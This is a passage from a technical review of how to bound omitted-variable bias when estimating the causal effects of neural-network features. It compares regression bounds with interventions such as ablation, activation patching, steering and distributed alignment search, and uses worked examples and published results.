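Researchers can avoid these problems by keeping the original feature as the variable of interest, or by adding the narrow features back together with weights fixed in advance. Either way, they must leave the pieces of the original feature out of the controls, which requires deciding which features are pieces. A feature for true statements that most people believe might be a piece of the truth feature, or it might track common belief, which the regression needs to control for. A high correlation with the truth feature can't distinguish these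 possibilities, because it would be expected in both cases. The best evidence would come from statements that are true but not widely believed, or widely believed but false.

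## Bounds when effects are not linear

The calculations so far treat effects as linear, which is a poor description of many neural networks. A concept may matter only when another one is present, or its very low and very high values may both move the output in the same direction. Leaving out a variable can then distort the estimated shape of an effect as well as its size.

### What a flexible model learns when a variable is missing

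Pfeuffer and colleagues assume only that the effects of X, which the model receives, and Z, which it does not, add up:

average of Y given X and Z = β₀ + f_X(X) + f_Z(Z)

The functions f_X and f_Z can have any shape, and each averages zero. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that the best possible model of Y using X alone is, apart from the constant,

f_X(X) + E[f_Z(Z) | X]

where E[f_Z(Z) | X] is the average effect of Z among inputs with the same X. This second term is the omitted-variable bias.

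In an invented example, X is the strength of a truth feature and Z is the length of the statement relative to the average. The network leans towards "True" for both very short and very long statements, so that y = X + Z² − 1. If X and Z are jointly normal with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, a flexible model that sees only X learns

X + 0.25(X² − 1)

The true slope is 1 everywhere, but the learned slope is 0 at X = −2 and 2 at X = 2. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the feature matters only when it is strong. A straight-line regression gives the correct slope of 1 here, but only because the false curve is symmetrical.

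### Removing a concept afterwards

A common remedy is to fit the model first and then subtract whatever Z predicts from its output. In the example, this leaves

X − 0.5Z + 0.25(X² − 1) − 0.0625(Z² − 1)

The result no longer varies with Z on average, but 94 percent of the false curve's variance remains. Some bias usually remains, because Z predicts only part of the bias caused by omitting it.

Subtraction also removes 0.5Z, the part of X's own effect that Z predicts, which Pfeuffer and colleagues call the mediated part. Even without bias, the method would recover only the residual effect, X − 0.5Z. Some methods instead force the predictions to be unrelated to Z during training. These avoid the omitted-variable bias but still lose the mediated part, and they recover the residual effect exactly only if the mediated part can be computed from X.

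Subtraction does give the correct residual effect when X determines Z exactly, as when Z records whether a photograph contains a visible ruler. But we then can't separate the direct effects of X and Z, because moving any function of Z from f_Z to f_X leaves every prediction unchanged.

If X is the whole activation and the concept can be read from it exactly, subtracting the concept from a fitted model works but gives only the residual effect. If X is a single feature, or the activation carries the concept imperfectly, subtraction leaves bias. As in the linear case, it is better to regress the concept out of the activations before fitting a linear model to the output. This gives the right coefficients if the concept's effect is linear. Adding the concept as a control instead can also handle a curved effect.

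Pfeuffer and colleagues compared such methods on networks that predict high alcohol consumption from UK Biobank brain scans. They resampled the training scans so that age predicted drinking, and the test scans so that it did not. The scores below are AUCs, the probability that a network ranks a random heavy drinker above a random person who does not drink heavily.

| Treatment of age | AUC |
|---|---|
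| None | 0.614 |
| Subtracted from the predictions | 0.614 |
| Regressed out of the last-layer features, then refitted | 0.624 |
| Linear information erased from the features, then refitted | 0.642 |
| Last layer refitted on age-balanced subsets | 0.672 |
| Added as a control in the last layer | 0.686 |

A network trained on age-balanced scans reached an AUC of 0.702. The control worked well only when the scans used to refit the network's last layer were different from those used to train the network. With the same scans for both, the AUC was 0.635. These scores measure prediction, and nobody knows the true effect of the brain images. However, controls also did better in simulations where the effect was known.

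The controls must, however, match the shape of the effects they control for. In one simulation, the effect of Z was a sine curve, but the control for Z was linear. The bias in the image effect grew with more training data because the network became better at inferring the nonlinear part of Z's effect from the image. A linear control for a concept could fail in the same way.

### Weights that turn outputs into an effect

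Pfeuffer and colleagues' method requires measurements of Z, but Chernozhukov and colleagues bound the bias without them. Their bound doesn't require the effects to be additive. They start from two outcome models. The short model g_s is the best prediction of the output from the feature and the named controls, and the long model g also uses the omitted variables. Both can be as flexible as the researcher likes.

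The effect of interest might be the average change in the output when a feature switches on, or the average slope. Many such effects equal a weighted average of outputs. The weights are called the Riesz representer, written α.

Suppose half the statements in a set are familiar, and 80 percent of the familiar ones and 20 percent of the unfamiliar ones are true. Truth adds 1 to the output and familiarity adds 2.

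| Statements | Share | Output | Long weight | Short weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, familiar | 40% | 3 | 1.25 | 2 |
| True, unfamiliar | 10% | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| False, familiar | 10% | 2 | −5 | −2 |
| False, unfamiliar | 40% | 0 | −1.25 | −2 |

The long weight of a true statement is 1 divided by the share of true statements at its level of familiarity. For a false statement, it is minus 1 divided by the share of false statements at that level. Rare combinations of truth and familiarity therefore get larger weights, which removes the link between the two. Multiplying each combination's share, output and long weight, then adding the products, gives the correct effect of 1. The short weights ignore familiarity and give 2.2.

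In a linear regression, the weight is the part of the feature that the controls do not predict, divided by the variance of that part. For an average slope, the weight depends on how quickly the density of the feature's strength falls or rises at that point.

### The general bound

Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the bias is the average product of two errors, one in the outcome model and one in the weights:

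long effect − short effect = average of (g − g_s)(α − α_s)

Its size can be written as

|bias| = |ρ| × C_Y × C_D × S

The terms are:

- S² is the mean squared error of the short outcome model times the mean square of the short weights.
- C_Y² is the share of the short model's squared error that the omitted variables would eliminate.
- C_D² is the proportional increase in the mean square of the weights when they take the omitted variables into account.
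- ρ is the correlation between the error in the outcome model and the error in the weights.

In the table, the short model predicts 2.6 for true statements and 0.4 for false ones, with a mean squared error of 0.64. The short weights have a mean square of 4, so S is √(0.64 × 4) = 1.6. Familiarity explains all the remaining error, so C_Y is 1. Adding familiarity raises the mean square of the weights from 4 to 6.25, so C_D is √((6.25 − 4)/4) = 0.75. The correlation ρ has absolute value 1. The product of S, C_Y, C_D and |ρ| is 1.2, which equals the difference between 2.2 and 1.

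In a linear regression, this bound becomes the partial R² formula from the robustness analysis, multiplied by |ρ|. Because it relied on linear regressions, Oster's method treated the truth feature's own curved effect as an unnamed concept. The general version avoids this problem because a flexible short model would learn the curve and leave no error, so S and the bound on the bias would both be zero.

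Researchers usually set |ρ| to 1, the worst case, but it can be much smaller. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an example in which the omitted variable U has a normal distribution, the treatment is D = U² and the outcome is Y = θD + U. U explains all the remaining variation in both D and Y, yet omitting it causes no bias in the estimate of θ because U and U² are uncorrelated. The same could happen with a feature that is active whenever some quantity is extreme in either direction, if the output also depends on the quantity's sign.

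In a network, ρ could also be small because the remainder contains unused near copies of the feature. When the truth-feature example included such a copy, the worst-case bias was 15.4 and the actual bias was 0.54, so ρ was at most 0.035. But assuming a small value would be risky. In an earlier version of their paper, Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest that researchers might set ρ² to 1/3 when they have no reason to expect the worst. In the truth-feature example without the copy, this would put the lower end of the range at 0.73, so the range would miss the true slope of 0.50.

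As in the linear case, assumptions about the link with the feature, here C_D, matter most. Older methods for yes/no treatments limit how much the omitted variable can change the odds of treatment for any individual, which is a stronger assumption than the bound requires. Chernozhukov and colleagues show how to convert such a limit into one on C_D. In the table, half the statements are true, so the odds are even. Learning that a statement is familiar or unfamiliar changes the odds by a factor of four. The conversion then gives a maximum C_D of 0.75, which equals the true value.

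Their main application is the effect of eligibility for a 401(k), an American retirement savings plan, on people's financial assets. Eligible people had $19,559 more on average. Controlling flexibly for income, age and other characteristics reduced the difference to about $9,000. An omitted characteristic of employers that explained 4 percent of the remaining variation in assets and 3 percent in eligibility could change this estimate by about $4,200, which would leave a positive effect.

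That conclusion depends on the 4 percent figure. If C_Y is 1, as it is for a logit, an omitted influence could remove the effect by explaining only about 0.6 percent of the remaining variation in eligibility. Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) apply the method to simulated customer data from Booking.com in *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML*, and point out that the bias is still finite when C_Y is 1.

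### What recorded activations can measure

Researchers can estimate the short effect and S from the feature, the controls and the output. Activations provide more information about the other terms. For a logit, C_Y is 1 if the remainder includes the rest of the network's state, so researchers do not have to estimate it.

To estimate C_D for a regression slope, researchers can train a model to predict the feature from the controls and the recorded remainder, then test it on new inputs. If the model explains 60 percent of the feature's remaining variance, the remainder determines at least that much, but a better model might explain more. A bound based on 60 percent could therefore be too tight. Unused copies have the opposite effect, making the bound too loose, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

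Measuring ρ requires the long outcome model and the long weights. A researcher who has both can calculate the long effect directly, without a bound. If the recorded remainder determines the feature exactly, the long weights do not exist, because no two inputs with the same remainder differ in feature strength.

### Fidelity and overlap

Lin and colleagues use this bound to study how text affects readers. The isolated effect of an attribute such as humour is its effect when the rest of the text is held constant, while the natural effect also includes the effect of whatever tends to accompany humour, such as optimism. Anything about the rest of the text that their representation leaves out becomes an omitted variable.

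S² has two parts. The mean squared error of the short outcome model, σ², measures fidelity, or how well the representation helps predict the outcome. The mean square of the short weights, ν², measures overlap, or how often similar texts occur both with and without the attribute. Lower values of σ² and ν² are better.

Richer representations tend to improve fidelity and worsen overlap. In the table of statements, adding familiarity reduces σ² from 0.64 to 0 but raises ν² from 4 to 6.25. If familiar statements were true 99 percent of the time and unfamiliar ones 1 percent, ν² would rise to 101. A few unusual statements would then have weights of about 100 and could dominate the estimate.

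Lin and colleagues first tested their method on Amazon reviews. They coded each review for ten categories of words, including internet slang, and generated numbers of "helpful" votes from those categories plus noise, so they knew each category's true effect. They then estimated the effect of one category at a time while controlling for between two and nine of the others. The estimates moved closer to the truth as they added controls, because the gain in fidelity (lower σ²) outweighed the loss of overlap (higher ν²). The design favoured this result, since the ten categories included everything that systematically affected the votes and rarely predicted one another well enough to cause overlap problems.

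The second test was the comparison described earlier between a clinical trial and Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide. The outcome was whether the person had lost more than 5 percent of their starting weight. Lin and colleagues tried word categories, embeddings, combinations of the two, and seven facts that a language model had extracted from the posts.

The confidence intervals were wide, and all contained both the trial's result and zero. The closest estimate came from SenteCon-Empath, which uses embeddings to score a text on a list of word categories. MPNet had by far the worst overlap, as expected from its extreme weights. BERT and RoBERTa did much better with equally long embeddings, so length alone does not determine overlap. Fidelity varied little. For some representations, the estimate of ν² was negative, which Lin and colleagues attribute to noise,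 since a mean square cannot be negative.

They also measured how much explanatory power the SenteCon-Empath representation lost when they removed a relevant category, such as exercise, or hid the drug names, body weights and words like "gain" in the posts. Omitted variables of that strength would not have made the point estimate negative. This form of benchmarking does not account for the sampling error that made the original intervals so wide.

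Their "robustness value", |τ/(σν)|, where τ is the estimated effect, is how large C_Y × C_D would have to be to reduce the effect to zero. In the table of statements, it is 2.2 / 1.6, or 1.4, compared with 0.72 for Cinelli and Hazlett's measure of the same name and 0.65 for the extreme threshold. Their value also rises when bias inflates the estimate. With the same σ and ν, the correct effect of 1 would give only 0.6. Choosing the representation with the highest value could therefore favour one that leaves more bias in the estimate.

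### Controls that preserve overlap

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, address the overlap problem by removing the attribute from the controls. They steer a language model with a dictionary feature to produce texts with more or less of some attribute, for researchers to show to randomly chosen readers. Steering may also change other properties of the texts, so they control for the texts' embeddings. But a good embedding also encodes the attribute, which destroys overlap. So they measure the attribute's strength in each text, regress it out of the embedding, and use what is left as controls. In simulations, these controls gave much better estimates of how the effect varies between texts than the full embeddings did.

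The method is less promising for recorded features. In a linear regression, controls cannot change a feature's coefficient once that feature has been regressed out of them, as with MCCE's pseudo-concepts. In the truth-feature example, regressing d out of both familiarity and u and then adding them as controls would raise R² to 1 but leave the slope at 1.35, the same as with no controls. The procedure improves overlap by removing from the controls the variation they share with the feature, which is the variation that causes the bias. The method makes more sense in an experiment designed to make the attribute nearly independent of everything else.

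In *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, Zhong, Keith and Field (2026) keep the shared variation but try to use fewer controls. They train an SAE with 128 features on text embeddings, with 32 active for each text. They then use a regression to select features that predict the treatment, adding more until a statistical test finds no evidence that the remaining features improve the prediction.

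The experiment used 18,331 newsgroup posts and a simulated treatment whose true effect was 2. A post's topic, such as computers or religion, affected both the treatment and the outcome, but the methods were given the post's text and not its topic. Matching compares treated and untreated posts that have similar values of the control variables, and discards posts without a match. Double machine learning combines predictions of the treatment and the outcome. The table gives averages over 100 simulations.

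| Controls and method | Bias | Treated posts kept | Intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | – | 0% |
| Topic model, matching | 0.104 | 2.1% | 28% |
| Full embedding, double machine learning | 0.191 | – | 0% |
| All SAE features, matching | 0.021 | 0.3% | 95% |
| Selected SAE features, matching | 0.027 | 4.8% | 77% |

Controlling for the full embedding was worse than not controlling. SAE features removed most of the bias, but using all of them meant discarding nearly every treated post. Selecting a subset of the features kept 16 times as many treated posts, but the confidence intervals were too narrow. In a sample of ten simulations, selection chose between 22 and 109 of the 128 features, so the subset was not always small.

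Results were less favourable for 62,007 EU legal documents, where five subject labels could apply in any combination. Matching on selected features had a low bias of 0.031 but kept only 0.4 percent of treated documents. A topic model had almost the same bias, 0.034, and kept 21 percent. Double machine learning with SAE features had a bias of 0.13, compared to 0.29 without controls.

Researchers can notice some failures of the method. When Zhong and colleagues used only 32 features, the selection step chose nearly all of them in the more complex cases, which suggested that the dictionary was too small. They could also read the labels of the selected features, which in the newsgroup test included Bible references and computer hardware standards, matching the simulated confounders. A researcher who expected religion to matter and found no such feature would have reason to doubt the result.

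For features inside a network, this kind of selection would favour near copies that the network does not use, which are the controls most likely to make the bias worse. Researchers could use gradients to restrict the selection to dictionary features that also influence the logit.

### From readers to networks

The bias formula applies to both readers and networks, and Lin and colleagues have also used it to study how models perform on unfamiliar text. Some of its assumptions are easier to satisfy for networks. Lin and colleagues' work on readers assumes that the text contains everything that confounds the effect, which is plausible if researchers assign texts to readers at random. A network's logits depend only on the text if its weights and instructions are fixed. The logits also don't vary from reader to reader, so a sufficiently good outcome model could reduce σ² to zero.

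Overlap is harder to achieve for a feature than for an attribute of text. Someone can write a true or false statement about almost any subject, but the network computes the truth feature and the rest of its state from the same words. Some combinations of the two may never occur, whatever the text. More data would not supply them, and a flexible outcome model would have to extrapolate the network's behaviour for those combinations.

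Holding the rest of the text constant is also different from holding the rest of the network's state constant. In the earlier example of rewriting a false statement as a true one, even a perfect estimate of the isolated text effect (0.95) would be almost twice the effect of the feature (0.5).

Chernozhukov and colleagues' bound on the average slope assumes that the feature's strength has a smooth distribution that fades to zero at its ends. Dictionary features violate this assumption because an SAE sets most strengths to exactly zero, so the weights for the average slope do not exist. Researchers can instead compare inputs where the feature is active with inputs where it is inactive, although this ignores differences in strength. They can also estimate a single slope for the feature while letting the controls have effects of any shape. The bound covers this slope without assuming a smooth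 distribution, but the slope may describe the feature's effect poorly if that effect is strongly curved.

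## Using interventions to check or replace the bound

Economists bound omitted-variable bias largely because they can't run the experiment that would remove it. Interpretability researchers can often run that experiment. They raise the truth feature by one, leave the rest of the activation unchanged and measure how far the logit moves. Because they decide when to make the change, it is independent of familiarity and any unnamed influence, so there is no omitted-variable bias to bound. This is a serious objection to using sensitivity analysis on networks, and for some claims it is decisive. For others, the edit introduces its own errors, which can be larger than the bias it removes.

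### What each intervention changes

Ablation sets a feature or component to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces part or all of an activation with its value on another input. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation. Concept erasure removes whatever lets a linear probe predict the concept. In each case, earlier computations and the activations at other positions in that layer stay the same, and later layers recompute their outputs from the edited activation.

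In the truth-feature example, y = 0.5d + x + 1.5u. Suppose that d, x and u each have their own direction at the edited position and that the later layers are linear.

| Intervention | What changes | Average change in y per unit of d |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation of the feature | d | 0.5 |
| Steering along the feature | d | 0.5 |
| Patching the feature | d | 0.5 |
| Patching the whole activation from a random input | d, x and u | 1.35 |
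| Erasing all linear information about d | d, and the parts of x and u that d predicts | 1.35 |

Only interventions that change d alone remove the confounding. Erasure reintroduces it because, to stop a probe from reading d, the method must also subtract 0.4d from x and 0.3d from u. As a result, y changes by 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.45 = 1.35 per unit of d, which is the slope from the regression without controls. Patching the whole activation gives the same number because inputs that differ by one in d also differ, on average, by 0.4 in x and 0.3 in u.

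The figure of 0.5 assumes that the edit changes only d, that the network processes the edited activation in its usual way, and that later layers don't compensate for the change. Real edits often violate these assumptions.

### Edits that move other concepts

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how precisely edits to a model's activations work. They hid the verbs in Wikipedia sentences and had the language model BERT choose between singular and plural forms. In a phrase like "the boy with the keys", they tried to change whether the activation encoded the subject (boy) as singular or plural, without changing how it encoded the noun nearer the verb (keys). They then used separate validation probes, trained on data in which the two nouns' grammatical numbers were unrelated, to read both properties from the edited activation.

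Completeness is 1 minus the distance between the probe's reading of the target property and the intended value. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the reading of the other property, as a share of the largest change possible. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose that after an edit from singular to plural, the probe assigns "plural" a probability of 0.9, but the probability it assigns to the nearer noun being plural falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Completeness is 0.9, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75, and reliability is 0.82.

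All six methods that Canby and colleagues tested showed a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity, and none was reliable at every layer. Edits that gave the property a new value were more reliable at all layers than edits that erased it. Nonlinear edits did better than linear ones in early and middle layers, but worse in later layers. The more reliable methods also changed BERT's answers more, which suggests that an unreliable edit can make a property seem less important than it is.

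Newer methods have improved on these scores. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for its own method on tests with Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M, although an older method was more selective on one set of sentences. But selectivity covers only properties that someone has trained a probe for. An edit could score 1 for the nearer noun and still change an influence that nobody has named, the same problem that made the regression slope wrong.

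### Dormant pathways

An edit can also change the output by a route the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how in a network with three hidden numbers. For an input x, the hidden numbers are (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The input affects the output only through h₃, because the output ignores h₁ and h₂ is always zero. Patching from an input x′ along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes the hidden values to ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), so the output becomes 2(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. The patch produces exactly the output for x′ without changing h₃. It does this by using the difference in h₁ between the two inputs to change h₂, which affects the output but is normally zero.

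For a small change, the effect of patching along a direction v of length 1 is approximately

effect = (g · v)(v · Δ)

where g is the gradient of the output and Δ is the difference between the two activations. A direction needs some overlap with g and some with Δ, but the two overlaps can come from unrelated parts of v.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to predict the recipient's name in sentences where two people go to a shop and one of them, named a second time, gives something to the other. Using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired answer, they found a direction in one feedforward block. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, whereas replacing the block's whole activation increased that preference by 8 percent. When they removed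 the part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore, the effect fell to 13.5 percent. In a similar test, the effect of a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds, fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 percent.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels "dormant" and "ignored" in the three-number network depend on the choice of coordinates, and other researchers dispute their reading of the real cases. But the comparison with the whole activation doesn't depend on those labels. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) made this comparison on 90 tasks in fourteen models. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

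At the last state before the output, copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as switching the input. DAS with its usual training objective moved the output a median of 1.64 to 3 times as far, depending on the model. Training DAS to match the effect of switching the input brought it within a median of 3 percent of that effect. Inside six small models, DAS with the usual objective had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. In one film-review task, copying the whole state at the verb produced 9 percent of the effect of switching the input, and copying only the learned direction produced 86 percent.

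Patching part of an activation can correctly produce a larger effect than patching all of it, because another part may push the other way. Suppose that, in the truth-feature example, u lowered y by 1.5 per unit, and making a statement true raised d by 1 and u by 0.3. Patching the whole activation would change y by only 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05, while patching d alone would correctly give 0.5. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested for such a hidden influence in sentences where the subject's number and the noun itself changed together. The excess was about as large with pairs that changed only the number. Changing only the training objective removed most of the excess, so most of it probably comes from the method. Researchers who want to check a regression slope should avoid directions trained to maximise the effect, and should report the whole-state effect next to their own.

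*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for anything that is inactive on natural inputs but influences behaviour after an edit. Edits that push activations outside their natural range can be harmless, so distance from that range is not enough to show that an edit has used a hidden pathway. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in pretrained models, so the true answer was known. On a task about gender, planted pathways dominated 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes. A test that looked for units active outside their usual range separated these false successes from genuine ones with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00, but only where the pathway produced such activity. The experiment shows that DAS will use hidden pathways when they are available, but not how common they are in ordinary models.

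### Redundancy and correction

Ablation can fail in the opposite way, by making an important component look irrelevant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this with a simple model, y = x + f, in which x normally equals an input u. Suppose a backup component f is zero while x = u and switches to u when x changes. Setting x to zero then leaves y at u, so the ablation has no effect even though x normally carries the entire signal. Ablating x also has no effect if f always equals −x, because the later component f then cancels x and y is always zero. The paper found that these two patterns describe real language models surprisingly well.

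In the backup case, a regression of y on x gives a slope of 1 and ablation gives an effect of 0. Both numbers are right, because the slope describes the route the network normally uses, while the ablation describes what happens after x is removed and the rest of the network responds. Researchers can measure the direct route by holding later components at their original values. They can also remove the backup along with x, but they have to find the backup first.

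Compensation can start in the next layer. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous one added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often added something similar, especially early in the network.

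Patrawala and colleagues also estimated how the next layer responds to small changes along particular directions. If its response to a change of size 1 is λ, then 1 + λ of the change remains. They examined the fifty directions in which a layer's contribution was largest, which together accounted for at least 15 percent of its variance. Where the next layer was correcting, many of these directions had λ near −1, so it cancelled the change, while others had λ near 0.5, so the change grew by half. They suggest that this cancellation may be why steering sometimes requires up to ten times a feature's highest natural strength, but they did not test that explanation. The effect of such strong steering may differ greatly from the effect of an ordinary change, which is a problem for anyone using it to estimate a coefficient.

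### Edits as instrumental variables

An edit that changes more than its target resembles a flawed instrumental variable. A valid instrument must be unrelated to any confounder, and it must affect the outcome only through the variable of interest. Economists call the second condition the exclusion restriction. Choosing at random which inputs to edit satisfies the first condition, but side effects violate the exclusion restriction.

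Suppose an edit raises d by θ and an unnamed influence u by s. The output then changes by βθ + γs. Dividing by θ gives the instrumental-variable estimate:

estimate = β + γ × s/θ

This is the omitted-variable formula with s/θ in place of δ. The inputs determine δ, but researchers can try to make s/θ small by designing a better edit. In the truth-feature example, an edit that raises d by 0.8 and u by 0.2 changes y by 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The estimate is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, which is closer to the true slope of 0.5 than the regression slope of 1.04 with familiarity as a control, but still too high.

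In *An Omitted Variable Bias Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Instrumental Variables*, Cinelli and Hazlett extend their earlier method to this problem. Their example is a study of 3,010 American men that uses growing up near a college as an instrument for years of schooling. Men who grew up near one had 0.32 more years of schooling and earned 4.2 percent more, which implies that a year of schooling raises wages by about 13 percent, compared with 7.5 percent from an ordinary regression. But places with colleges may also have better schools or richer families.

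Cinelli and Hazlett bound the error by testing candidate values of the effect, τ. They subtract τ times schooling from earnings and regress the result on the instrument. The coefficient should be zero if τ is correct and the instrument is valid. Because this is an ordinary regression, the partial R² formula gives how far omitted influences could move the coefficient. The range includes every τ for which those influences could make the coefficient consistent with zero. In the schooling study, influences that explained 0.67 percent of the remaining variance in both proximity and earnings would make the estimate statistically insignificant. In the extreme scenario, they would need to explain only 0.05 percent of the variance in proximity.

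Using this method for edits to a network is a proposal. Researchers would edit a random half of the inputs and treat the edit as the instrument. If the edit moves an influence by k of its usual standard deviations, the influence explains this share of the variance in who was edited:

R² = k² / (k² + 4)

In the example, the edit moves y by 0.34 standard deviations, so it explains 2.7 percent of the variance in y. In the extreme scenario, side effects could account for the whole change only if they moved the combined contribution of everything else by at least 0.34 of its own standard deviations. If researchers can argue that side effects move this contribution by at most 0.2 standard deviations, the slope must lie between 0.41 and 1.27. This range contains the true slope of 0.50, and the actual side effect is about 0.17 standard deviations. If side effects could reach 0.8 standard deviations,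 as large as the intended change in d, there would be no finite bound.

Canby and colleagues measure completeness and selectivity. Here, low completeness means a small θ, which magnifies any side effect, and low selectivity means a large s. Validation probes could therefore provide values of k for named concepts, and the largest of these could serve as a benchmark for unnamed ones. As before, the benchmark should also include groups of concepts.

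This method can't handle dormant pathways. If an influence is always zero on natural inputs, its usual standard deviation is zero, so any movement is infinitely large by comparison. R² is then 1, and the bound is infinite. Researchers would have to rule out such pathways by other means, such as the comparison with the whole state. They should also calculate the shares across different inputs, because comparing each input only with its own edited version removes the natural variation that k depends on.

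### Changing the text

Researchers can avoid unnatural activations by changing the input instead, so that the network computes every activation itself. This method also works when researchers can see only the model's outputs. However, it is difficult to change one concept in a text without changing anything else.

In the CEBaB benchmark, people rewrote restaurant reviews to change the food, service, noise or ambiance. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) point out in *LIBERTy* that such rewrites only approximate what the review would have been, so they instead simulate the process that produces the text. Their three datasets contain interviews with nurses about workplace violence, medical forum posts and job applicants' personal statements.

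For each text, equations and random noise determine the concepts, such as gender, education and work experience. GPT-4o then writes the text from those concepts, an invented persona and a template, with no randomness in its choice of words. To change a concept, Toker and colleagues keep the noise, persona and template the same, recalculate any concepts that depend on the changed one, and have GPT-4o write the text again. The difference between a model's outputs on the two texts is the reference effect.

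They tested how well explanation methods predict these effects for five models. Error is the distance between the predicted and actual change in the model's output probabilities, so zero is perfect. Order is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly predicts which of two concept changes raises a probability more, and guessing would get about half right.

| Method | Error | Order |
|---|---|---|
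| Matching with an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Linear erasure (medical posts, open models only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching compares the model's output on a text with its output on the most similar existing text that has the new concept value. Erasure did worst, which fits the earlier calculation. But erasure was also at a disadvantage because it deletes a concept, while the reference changes the concept to a particular value.

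Rewriting by a language model had beaten matching on CEBaB, but the order reversed on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models imitate human editing well, so they score highly when human edits are the reference. In LIBERTy, changing one concept can also affect others, and a rewriter may lack the information to tell which. The reversal shows how much a benchmark's result depends on how it defines the effect. LIBERTy's reference is exact only for its simulated world, with text written by GPT-4o.

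These datasets could also test the bounds from earlier sections, in what is again a proposal:

1. Choose a concept and take its effect on the model's output from the pairs of texts.
2. Regress the output on that concept and the others, but hide one that influences both. In the job data, for example, one could estimate the effect of work experience while hiding gender.
3. Use the remaining concepts as benchmarks to calculate a range, and check whether it contains the effect from step 1.
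4. Repeat this for other concepts, models and groups of hidden concepts, and report how often the range contains the effect and how wide it is.

The width of the range matters because a range from minus to plus infinity would always succeed. Each LIBERTy dataset has at least eight concepts, which gives at least 56 combinations of one target and one other concept, although hiding the other concept would cause bias in only some of them. CEBaB has 12 such combinations. The controls must leave out any concept through which the target acts, since the reference includes that part of the effect.

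If a bound passed this test, there would be some reason to trust it for claims about text. It could still fail for a feature inside the network, because the feature's effect can differ from the effect of rewriting the text. Planted pathways like Liu's would be a better test for features, since researchers know exactly what they hid.

### Which evidence supports which claim

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues also set out what each level of evidence about refusal can and cannot support:

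| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| An activation predicts refusal | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Replacing the activation changes how often the model refuses | Editing here changes refusal on the tested prompts | This is the mechanism of refusal, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
| On one prompt, an edit would have turned compliance into refusal | The edit would have caused refusal in that run | The edit would do so on other prompts |

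Even evidence at the right level may fit several explanations. Patching can show that a component is sufficient to change a behaviour, but other components may also be sufficient, and the model may not need this one. Steering can control a behaviour without showing that the model normally controls it the same way. Many dictionaries can reconstruct activations equally well, so good reconstruction doesn't show that a particular set of features is the right one.

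Some researchers argue that a method is good enough if it succeeds on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues respond that this success will carry over to new situations only if the tasks rule out other explanations that would work equally well on them but fail elsewhere. That requirement is reasonable for safety, where the new situations are often the ones that matter, but it is a demanding standard for research that is still exploratory.

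They consider claims about single runs largely unverifiable without further supervision. For a deterministic network, this seems too pessimistic about one part of the problem, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with a specified edit and observe the result, whereas economists can't rerun a person's life. But rerunning the prompt can't establish whether the edit changed the named concept and nothing else.

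A bounded regression slope can support a claim about the effect of an edit, but only if the assumed limit on omitted influences is right. An actual edit replaces that assumption with another one, about side effects. The choice between recording the remainder, intervening and bounding therefore depends on which assumption researchers can check:

- If they have the model's weights and can make the edit that the claim describes, they should intervene. They should measure how far the feature and other concepts move, keep the edit within the feature's usual range, and compare the effect with that of the whole state.
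- If they can't make a clean edit but can compute the remainder's contribution to the output, they should record it and add it to the regression. This works best when the later computation is nearly linear, which they can test by checking whether gradients correctly predict the effect of small changes.
- If they have only recorded activations and outputs, or can compute the remainder's contribution only roughly, they should bound the bias. With access to outputs alone, they can change the text, provided the claim is about text.

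Researchers who can use more than one of these methods should compare the results, because the methods fail for different reasons. With familiarity as the benchmark, the regression in the truth-feature example gave a range of 0.29 to 1.79, and the imperfect edit gave 0.41 to 1.27. If the second range had been 2 to 3, the two would not overlap, so at least one of the assumptions behind them would have to be wrong. The assumption about the edit's side effects would be easier to investigate.

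## Errors that the bounds do not cover

A claim about a feature can be wrong even if the feature's slope holds up under every bound on omitted variables and an edit gives a similar number. The feature may miss many instances of the concept in its label, or researchers may have picked it from thousands because its result was unusually large. A network with random weights might give the same result, or the result might hold only for the inputs the researchers used.

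### Features that miss their concept

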